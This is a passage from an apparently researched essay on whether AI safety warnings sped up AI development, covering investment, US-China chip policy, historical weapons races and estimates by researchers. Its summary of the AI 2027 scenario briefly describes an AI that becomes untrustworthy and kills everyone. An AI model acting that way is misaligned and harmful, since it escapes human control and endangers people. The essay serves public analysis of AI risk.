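Most of that growth was probably profit. Hedgeweek puts the fund's gains since launch at more than 1,000%. At that rate, less than $2 billion invested at launch would have grown into $20 billion. So the essay and its author's reputation may have drawn in a few billion dollars, less than Amazon alone invested in Anthropic.

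The fund also mostly bought shares and options on the stock market, so its money went to the sellers rather than to the chipmakers or data centre companies. Heavy buying can still push up a company's share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money for expansion. A former strategist in the effective altruism community told Goldman that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital". That was doubtful at $1.5 billion but became more plausible in 2026, when the fund was much larger and was borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

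Because the fund had invested borrowed money, its selling affected the market as much as its buying. When chip shares fell in July 2026, lenders demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell shares, which pushed prices down further. He sold most of the fund's public portfolio to Citadel, a larger investment firm, for more than 10% below its market value, and was left with about $10 billion. Roytburg reported that Aschenbrenner had kept the fund's stake in Anthropic, but Dina later reported that the fund had sold it (*Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*, 2026).

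None of this changed Aschenbrenner's mind. In November he told his investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028*). His fund had lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. It has stopped borrowing and isn't accepting new investors for now. Over two years, it probably made expansion slightly cheaper for the companies it favoured, while the big technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

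### The pause letter, AI 2027 and METR's graph

The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause probably attracted very little money. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two months after Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI. Investors who read about the letter had already been reading about ChatGPT since November. The letter also didn't give Musk, who signed it, the idea of starting a rival, because he had already registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March.

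*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, reached at least one very senior official. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, wrote it with four others, including Scott Alexander. In the story, an American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company has to decide whether to slow down when its AI begins to look untrustworthy. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AI kills everyone.

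Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the US could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He took the scenario seriously but still saw China as a reason to keep going. However, the scenario can't have been the source of his view, because he had argued for faster AI development in Paris that February, before it came out.

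In March 2025 the testing organisation METR published a graph of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It wanted to know when AI systems might become able to act dangerously without help, but investors can use the same trend to estimate when the systems might be able to do a day's paid work. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, used the trend in an essay, *2026: This is AGI*, to encourage founders to build companies around AI agents.

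Investors clearly used safety research as a sales forecast in that case, but this doesn't show that the research led them to invest more. Sequoia had already backed OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. Companies would also have published their own evidence that agents were improving, since they wanted to sell those agents. METR had nothing to sell, so its main contribution was to make that evidence more believable.

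### How safety arguments entered the contest with China

American fear of losing to China in AI is older than any of these publications. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using this fear to their advantage. That same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would put the US behind China. Military suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI used China to argue for larger defence budgets.

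The movement added the idea that the first country to build AGI might dominate the world permanently. Nick Bostrom had called this a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence*. After ChatGPT's release, some of President Biden's advisers began to think this way and to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly.

People with ties to the movement also helped to design the main policy. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the US restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. According to Transformer, which relies on reporting by *Wired*, much of the groundwork came from a few people who had spent time at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy funded CSET,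 fellowships that placed AI specialists in government, and the RAND Corporation, another research organisation that influenced the administration. Transformer gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its funder's part in a policy it criticises.

Others in government had ordinary strategic reasons to restrict chips. In 2021, a commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. The US would probably have adopted some controls even if no one from the movement had been involved. But fear of AGI gave officials a reason to target the chips used to train the largest models, and to do so before most politicians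 had heard of ChatGPT.

Dario Amodei argued for the controls from within the industry. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente" in which democracies would scale up AI quickly and deny chips to their rivals. Under this plan, authoritarian countries could share in AI's benefits if they became more democratic, but would otherwise face a militarily superior alliance. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei wanted the US and its allies to be far enough ahead to develop AI carefully.

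### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing this idea into the mainstream five months earlier. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, told Goldman that when he read Aschenbrenner's essay, he could imagine "some general or national security person" deciding that it required action.

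The commissioners gave their own reasons for recommending that the US race to build AGI. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the US had to get there first. Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards it. But Obsolete found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in the parts recommending the race, and no evidence there that China was racing to build it.

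The evidence from China suggested the opposite. Gwern cited Steve Hsu, a commentator who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. After meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024, Hsu reported that nobody there was funding an AI arms race. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan focuses on using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

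Little of Aschenbrenner's political programme has been carried out. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, finds that he did much better on computing and energy than on politics, where most of his proposals went unfulfilled or events went against them. The US government hasn't taken over the leading laboratories, and it has loosened the chip controls instead of tightening them. He probably changed how people in Washington talked about AI more than what the government did.

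### Did the warnings heat the contest or restrain it?

The chip controls held China back somewhat. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, though much of that gap comes from American companies' spending. The controls also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek built R1 with weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. Anyone can download R1, so other countries also benefited from these efficiency gains.

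In the US, R1 became an argument for removing safety rules. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, cited it to defend the president's decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. R1 made that decision easier to defend, but it can't have been the reason for it, because Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out.

Under Trump, the belief that AGI was near lost influence, and export controls lost some support as a result. In December 2025 he approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends the decision by arguing that AI progress had levelled off. That claim about progress hasn't held up, but Brookings is right that the case for strict controls depends heavily on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Nvidia and Sacks believed in a race with China without needing a theory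 about AGI, and they wanted to win it by selling American technology everywhere.

The people who most effectively used fear of China to argue against safety rules were mostly the movement's opponents. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. Companies would have made these arguments even if nobody had worried about extinction. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei did worry about it, and when they also said that America had to win, the idea became harder to dismiss as lobbying.

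Fear of AI has also restrained the contest. In March 2025 Schmidt and other technology leaders warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Schmidt and his co-authors, including Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that rivals might sabotage such a project rather than let it succeed. By the spring of 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a growing number of Trump's officials shared the safety concerns that Sacks had mocked. In September the US announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

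On balance, the movement made the contest more about AGI and made chips its main weapon. It probably slowed Chinese companies more than it sped up American ones, which already had enough commercial reason to hurry. The greater harm may be to trust between the two countries. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that talk of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. That phrase came from Trump's plan, not the movement, but the chip controls had already given Chinese officials reason to think that the US wanted to hold their country back.

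### Is danger a sales pitch?

Some critics think AI companies issue warnings to attract money. In September 2026, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from saying their products might endanger humanity. Its report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), pointed to the coming elections and to the fortunes that Anthropic, OpenAI and their investors could make by selling shares to the public. It also suggested that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own regulation. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, said the companies were more comfortable talking about extinction than about surveillance or the AI systems that armies already use to kill people. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused some of its training.

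Alexander answered the more cynical versions of this charge in October. He argued that the warnings aren't a corporate invention, because people outside the companies share the fear. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. People have also been willing to give up money to issue warnings. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise it.

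Hinton is less independent than Alexander suggests, since he worked for Google for about ten years before he began to campaign. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the survey. But this evidence, together with Amodei's 2013 arguments about superintelligence, is more than enough to show that the companies didn't make the fear up.

The Associated Press reported that they saw Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders, but it didn't accuse them of insincerity. A chief executive can believe every warning they give and still choose when to speak and which dangers to stress. Shoker's complaint is about those choices, so a debate from 2013 doesn't rebut it.

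The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. They invite regulation, and Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, partly because of concern about the safety of its latest models. He said he was willing to tell investors that safety measures had lost them money (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). But he also hinted that OpenAI's business wasn't ready, so the company may not have given up much by waiting.

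A warning's sincerity matters when judging the person who gives it, but an investor can profit from the warning either way. Aschenbrenner has almost all of his wealth in his fund, according to a spokesperson, so he presumably believes what he wrote. That investment is also one of the reasons other people trusted him with their money.

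## Has fear of a technology sped it up before?

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Sam Altman borrowed its name for the laboratory he proposed to Elon Musk in 2015. Critics cite it because some of the scientists who pressed for the bomb did so out of fear. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) argues that well-meaning experts twice helped the US sprint against a totalitarian rival that wasn't sprinting, for the bomb in the 1940s and for long-range missiles in the 1950s. Some of those experts later called this the worst mistake of their lives.

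The history of the atomic bomb supports only part of this, since one of the same frightened scientists also made a serious attempt to slow things down.

### Szilard's secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more atoms, and so on. He realised that this might be used to make a bomb, and told few people. In January 1939 he learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom, and he began asking physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject.

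Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the plan from the physicists' papers. They would send their work to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing it. Laboratories in the US, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, whose first response had been "Nuts!", also agreed, though reluctantly.

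Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to keep its results secret. The French disliked secrecy, needed discoveries to raise money, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. On 22 April they published an estimate that each split atom released three or four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. The paper soon prompted scientists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments, and so did more to start the German and British programmes than any of Szilard's warnings.

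He probably couldn't have kept the secret for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, once they knew uranium could split.

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured carbon and found that it absorbed very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and Fermi gave in. German physicists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and abandoned carbon. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

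Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, concludes that his secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

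### The letter and the MAUD report

While Szilard was trying to keep physicists quiet, he was also trying to interest a government. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he and Albert Einstein began work on a letter to President Roosevelt at a meeting on 30 July 1939. The letter said it now seemed almost certain that a chain reaction in uranium would soon be possible. Einstein signed it, and it reached Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist.

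The US spent little on the bomb at first, which suggests that Einstein's letter to Roosevelt wasn't vital, although the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt" that it was. In the three years after Roosevelt read the letter, the US spent about $15 million on the bomb, less than 1% of the $1.83 billion it had spent by the end of the war. The historian Wellerstein adds in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941 the committee had decided that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. If nothing had changed after that, Wellerstein thinks, the US probably wouldn't have had one ready by the summer of 1945.

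News from Britain changed the situation. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. An earlier French estimate had been at least 13 tons. A British committee codenamed MAUD checked the idea and reported in July 1941 that about 10 kilograms would be enough.

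Briggs put the British reports in his safe without showing them to his committee, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, who worked on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and persuaded the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence to take up the cause. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but to ask again before going beyond research and development. The full industrial effort began a year later.

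The MAUD report therefore mattered far more than Einstein's letter. The letter led to funding for some early experiments, but Einstein told Roosevelt only that a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee. The British told Roosevelt's advisers that a bomb was practical and, wrongly, that it would be cheap. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times the MAUD estimate, and an accurate figure might have made the project much harder to approve.

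Fear still drove the work, because it motivated the British. Frisch and Peierls wrote that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb, so the best response was to have one too. But a calculation persuaded officials to spend large sums, after Einstein's warning to Roosevelt had mostly failed to. Similarly, Google executives had heard about superintelligence for years, but they committed to an all-out race to build language models only after ChatGPT showed that the public wanted a chatbot.

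### After Germany dropped out

In June 1942 Germany decided against a large bomb programme, mainly because it would take too long to affect the war and would take labour and materials that the army needed. The Allies kept fearing a German bomb for more than two years. A British spy, Paul Rosbaud, may have reported the German decision in 1942, but *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* concedes that the evidence is thin. By November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an American mission that searched Europe for German nuclear work, had concluded that Germany had no bomb (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Race for the Bomb*).

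The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, at the end of 1944 because his reason for being there no longer applied. Belfield notes that he was the only scientist to resign for that reason, and that a threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. By then the project had huge factories, a deadline and another enemy, Japan. Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition never reached Truman. One official had told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent on the project.

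Belfield thinks the scientists brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, because the US would have found it hard to justify the Manhattan Project in peacetime. At its peak, the project took about 0.4% of national income. A decade is probably too long, and a delay of several years seems more likely, perhaps with the US and the Soviet Union finishing closer together. Fission was widely known by 1939, and the Cold War would have given both countries a motive within a few years. The bomb would also have become cheaper, because small American and Soviet teams built centrifuges after the war that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods.

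The American bomb project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved the Soviets one to two years. He still thinks it was reasonable for the scientists to race Germany, given what they knew, and Belfield agrees that they were arguably right at the time. That makes continuing after November 1944 much harder to defend than starting.

### Bombers, missiles and the hydrogen bomb

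In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Belfield writes that the Soviets had about 30 of their main type in 1956 and built only 93 in all, while the American fleet grew to more than 2,500. Most of the American planes were medium-range B-47s, which the air force had been buying in large numbers since the Korean War, before anyone talked of a "bomber gap". Fear of a gap therefore can't explain most of the growth, but it did help the air force get more of the larger B-52s.

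Fear of a "missile gap" followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. By the summer of 1958, American estimates were that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles within one to three years. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent a surprise attack. He didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, compared with about 40 for the US.

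Belfield thinks this mistake brought the missiles forward by around five years, but the dates don't fit well. President Eisenhower had given the intercontinental missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union was the first to test one successfully, in August 1957. So there was a real race to develop the missile. The mistake was about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, and it probably affected the size of the American force more than the date of the first missile. Secrecy helped the mistake persist. The army and navy had doubted the high estimates, but few people heard their objections, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. It then built 1,000 missiles of a newer type, the Minuteman.

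Such sprints are not always a mistake, as a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out, and with the hydrogen bomb the rival was real. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. Truman then had to decide whether to pursue the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. His scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and hoped other countries would join the US in renouncing it. Truman overruled his advisers in January 1950.

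The US tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a true one in 1955. Soviet physicists had begun work before Truman decided to pursue the bomb, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, alarm in Washington sped up the American bomb but had little effect on whether the Soviet Union built one. Soviet interest had, however, grown partly from spies' reports of early American research.

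### Biological weapons

Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led Japan's biological weapons programme in the 1930s, is said to have concluded from the Geneva Protocol of 1925 that biological weapons must work, since governments had bothered to ban them. Historians including Sheldon Harris, who wrote a history of the programme, connect Ishii's interest with the treaty. But Ishii was also ambitious, had toured laboratories in Europe and America, and told his superiors that other countries were already doing such research. The ban was at most one of his reasons, and it was also a useful argument for getting money.

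The Soviet case is better documented. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the US would give up biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history. Belfield attributes this partly to a false Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead and would cheat. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, say another motive was to fund Soviet biology, which had fallen badly behind. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won money for it by telling the country's leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. American intelligence may have encouraged the expansion by feeding Soviet spies false reports about secret weapons research.

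Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons without a rival to race against. In a memo of April 1999, which the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. American officials had been saying so. In 1997 the defence secretary held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could threaten a city. Al-Qaeda set up a small laboratory in Afghanistan but had produced no usable weapon when America invaded in 2001.

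Zawahiri's memo is the clearest evidence that a warning can give somebody the idea of making a weapon, because he says so himself, in private. It also shows the limits of the effect, since al-Qaeda wanted a weapon but lacked the skill to make one, and the warnings had told it very little about how.

### When alarm slowed the work

These cases are a biased sample because weapons that people rushed to build leave factories and memoirs behind, which makes them easier to remember than experiments that nobody did. Readers of Belfield's essay made a similar objection, and he replied that he had meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not as a claim about what usually happens.

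The best-known case of restraint began in 1971, when the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he dropped the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to suspend the riskiest work on recombinant DNA, meaning DNA combined from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

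The delay was short. By 1978 a new company, Genentech, had used bacteria to make human insulin, and the authorities loosened the rules as the feared accidents didn't happen. But the alarm made scientists wait and take precautions, and it didn't start a race among the laboratories that joined the pause. Meanwhile, Soviet weapons scientists were secretly adopting the same techniques.

A newer case concerns "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and stopped. Nobody is known to be close to making one, so scientists have given up little by holding back so far, and it is too early to know whether their restraint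 will last.

### Fear of the owner and fear of the thing

What people feared explains these outcomes better than how much they feared it. Szilard in 1939, the US Air Force in 1957 and the Soviet leaders in the 1970s feared that an enemy would have a weapon they lacked, so they hurried. Berg and the mirror-life researchers feared the organism itself, whoever made it, so they stopped. People split the same way over the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi thought it evil in anyone's hands, while the officials who overruled them were worried about Stalin having it.

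Believing it has a rival isn't enough by itself to make a country race. In 1969 the US believed it had a rival in biological weapons and still closed its programme, largely because Nixon's advisers thought germs added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. Restraint is easier when few people are involved, since people who know one another can agree to wait, but it can still fail. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and one refusal ended Szilard's pact.

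Fear of AI itself and fear of who would own it both led people into the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear AI itself and decided that he wasn't ready to build one. OpenAI's founders also feared it, but in their emails they wrote at length about who would own it, and they started a laboratory. In this respect, OpenAI's origins resemble those of the Manhattan Project more than those of Asilomar.

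The comparison has limits, some of which Ord sets out. AI is not in itself a weapon, the world isn't in a total war, and companies do much of the work. Also, only a frightened government would have paid for the bomb, whereas AI companies now earn billions from ordinary users. The precedent therefore best fits the years before ChatGPT, when a laboratory that wanted to build AGI depended on funders with unusual beliefs.

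Those were also the years when an agreement like Berg's would have been easiest to reach. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference at Asilomar, and Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk were among those who endorsed a list of principles. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But the principles didn't specify any experiments to postpone, and AI had no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health, which could refuse to fund a laboratory that broke the rules.

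Belfield advises making sure there is a race before joining it. That applies better to governments than to AI companies, which clearly compete. In 2024 Americans were calling for a national sprint to AGI with little evidence that China had begun one. Ord draws a different lesson from the Soviet spies, one that matters for anyone who hopes to get ahead and then use the lead to work on safety. He estimates that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside AI development, because a leader who leaves it until the end may have almost no time to do it.

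## How large do those involved think the effect was?

The people involved have guessed that AI was sped up by anything from a few days to four years, but they aren't all estimating the same thing. The lowest figure covers one researcher's work, several cover the release of ChatGPT, and the highest is an upper limit for the whole AI safety movement. Others have said, without giving a number, that the movement sped up AI. How much weight to give such a remark depends on whether it was an admission, an accusation or a compliment.

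### Compliments and accusations

On 3 February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". His reasons were that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Smoking Robot's newsletter article *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post.

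Critics of the movement like to quote Altman's remark, but he was talking about somebody else, so it isn't an admission. Since he was trying to build AGI himself, he meant it at least partly as praise. It also suited him, because Yudkowsky was one of the best-known people arguing that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and that warning sounds less convincing from a man who helped to start the industry. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence he had on Altman must have come through his writing or through other people.

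Altman's point about DeepMind holds up, since Yudkowsky hosted the conference where Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel. Altman is also best placed to say why he started OpenAI, although his emails from 2015 are mostly about Google, and the book he recommended that year was Nick Bostrom's. But his claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is hard to believe. Geoffrey Hinton's group made deep learning work in 2012 with no help from Yudkowsky, and neither DeepMind nor OpenAI would have got far without deep learning.

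Elon Musk gets more blame than praise. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Musk, who then turned to building AGI himself and controlling as much of it as he could. Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, thinks Yudkowsky is badly wrong about the danger, so he has reason to favor a story in which the warnings backfired. He also leaves out that Musk had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind before the book appeared.

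Yudkowsky made a similar accusation in 2021, when he said that OpenAI's launch had ruined humanity's chances. In his 2026 court testimony, Musk claimed credit for helping to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He had no reason in that lawsuit to suggest that he had made AI more dangerous.

### What people have admitted

Admissions usually deserve more weight because most people are reluctant to make them. Geoffrey Irving, for example, acknowledged that technical safety work inside companies speeds up AI, but he was describing such work in general and gave no figure.

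Richard Ngo listed cases in which alignment research made AI more valuable to customers and so attracted investment. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise very capable AI, replied in a 2026 comment on *What just happened?* that many of these cases seemed right to him. He thinks the effect is more or less unavoidable, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems. Marks works for one of the companies Ngo was criticising, so he had little reason to exaggerate the effect. He also said that companies compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, with alignment a distant second. If so, the effect he conceded can only be fairly small.

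Jaan Tallinn admits that his plan to influence AI companies by investing in them failed, but he doubts that his money made Anthropic grow faster. Yudkowsky's 2008 confession concerned AI designs he never built, so it is about his intentions rather than any effect on AI.

Ngo would like influential people to write retrospectives on what they got right and wrong, and he names Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky among those who have not done so. When Karnofsky's foundation explained its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it gave no estimate of how much the money might speed up AI.

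Ngo mainly admits to having kept quiet. He found that he had once voted down an early post that questioned OpenAI, probably because he was afraid of alienating the company. He is much blunter about the movement as a whole, saying that its effect on AI was not subtle and that the launch of ChatGPT was one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

Ngo won't estimate the size of the effect, because he thinks nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise, least of all people with careers to defend. One reader replied that if Ngo wanted to discredit the movement's way of working, the size of the harm should matter. Ngo conceded that he couldn't show that an honest accounting would find a net negative effect, and said he was relying on how skewed the arguments had been.

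He did not keep to that position. In the same discussion he wrote that the movement's rationalisations had driven "an enormous proportion of total capabilities work", a claim about size that depends on the same judgements he says nobody can make. Ngo has an interest too, as another reader pointed out. His criticism of the movement has won him a good deal of approval, perhaps more than his job at OpenAI did.

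### A few days

Paul Christiano is unusual in having estimated the size of his own contribution. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the work he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and long afterwards he added a footnote with what he called a wild guess. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

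The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. The claim is also substantial. If the whole field consisted of 6,000 equally productive researchers, each would account for less than 0.02% of progress, and Christiano would be claiming about 18 times as much. He wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, but he didn't think a week's acceleration had done much harm, partly because so few people were working on the danger in 2018 that an extra week would have achieved little.

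Christiano was defending his own record, so a small estimate is in his interest. Ngo complains that the original post didn't mention ChatGPT. The estimate also leaves out everyone else on the team, including Dario Amodei and Irving. A more serious problem is that multiplying a percentage by four years assumes that AI progress is steady and that each person adds a little to it. That assumption is fine for most research, but if RLHF helped to set off a boom that changed how much everybody else spent, the estimate would leave out the main effect.

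Christiano also has a general reason to expect small effects. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they weren't trying especially hard to speed up its development, and each additional person working on a problem at the same time adds less than the one before. He accepts that the details of a particular case could outweigh this general argument.

If people from the safety movement did 1% of the relevant work for ten years and were about as productive as everyone else, they would have saved about five weeks. Ngo disputes the assumption that they had only average productivity. He thinks people who could think clearly enough to take AGI seriously produced orders of magnitude more progress than equally clever researchers who didn't, even when they weren't trying to. If they were ten times as productive as average, they would have saved about a year.

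The history gives each of them some support. A handful of people who worried about AI played a large part in GPT-3 and RLHF. But Google researchers who didn't share that worry invented the transformer, and Alec Radford's work on GPT-1 had nothing to do with alignment, so people outside the movement also saw what would work.

### Ten billion dollars

In early 2023, during a public argument with Christiano, Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which Christiano disputed. Habryka raised his estimate to about $15 billion after the bank UBS reported that ChatGPT had grown faster than any previous consumer application.

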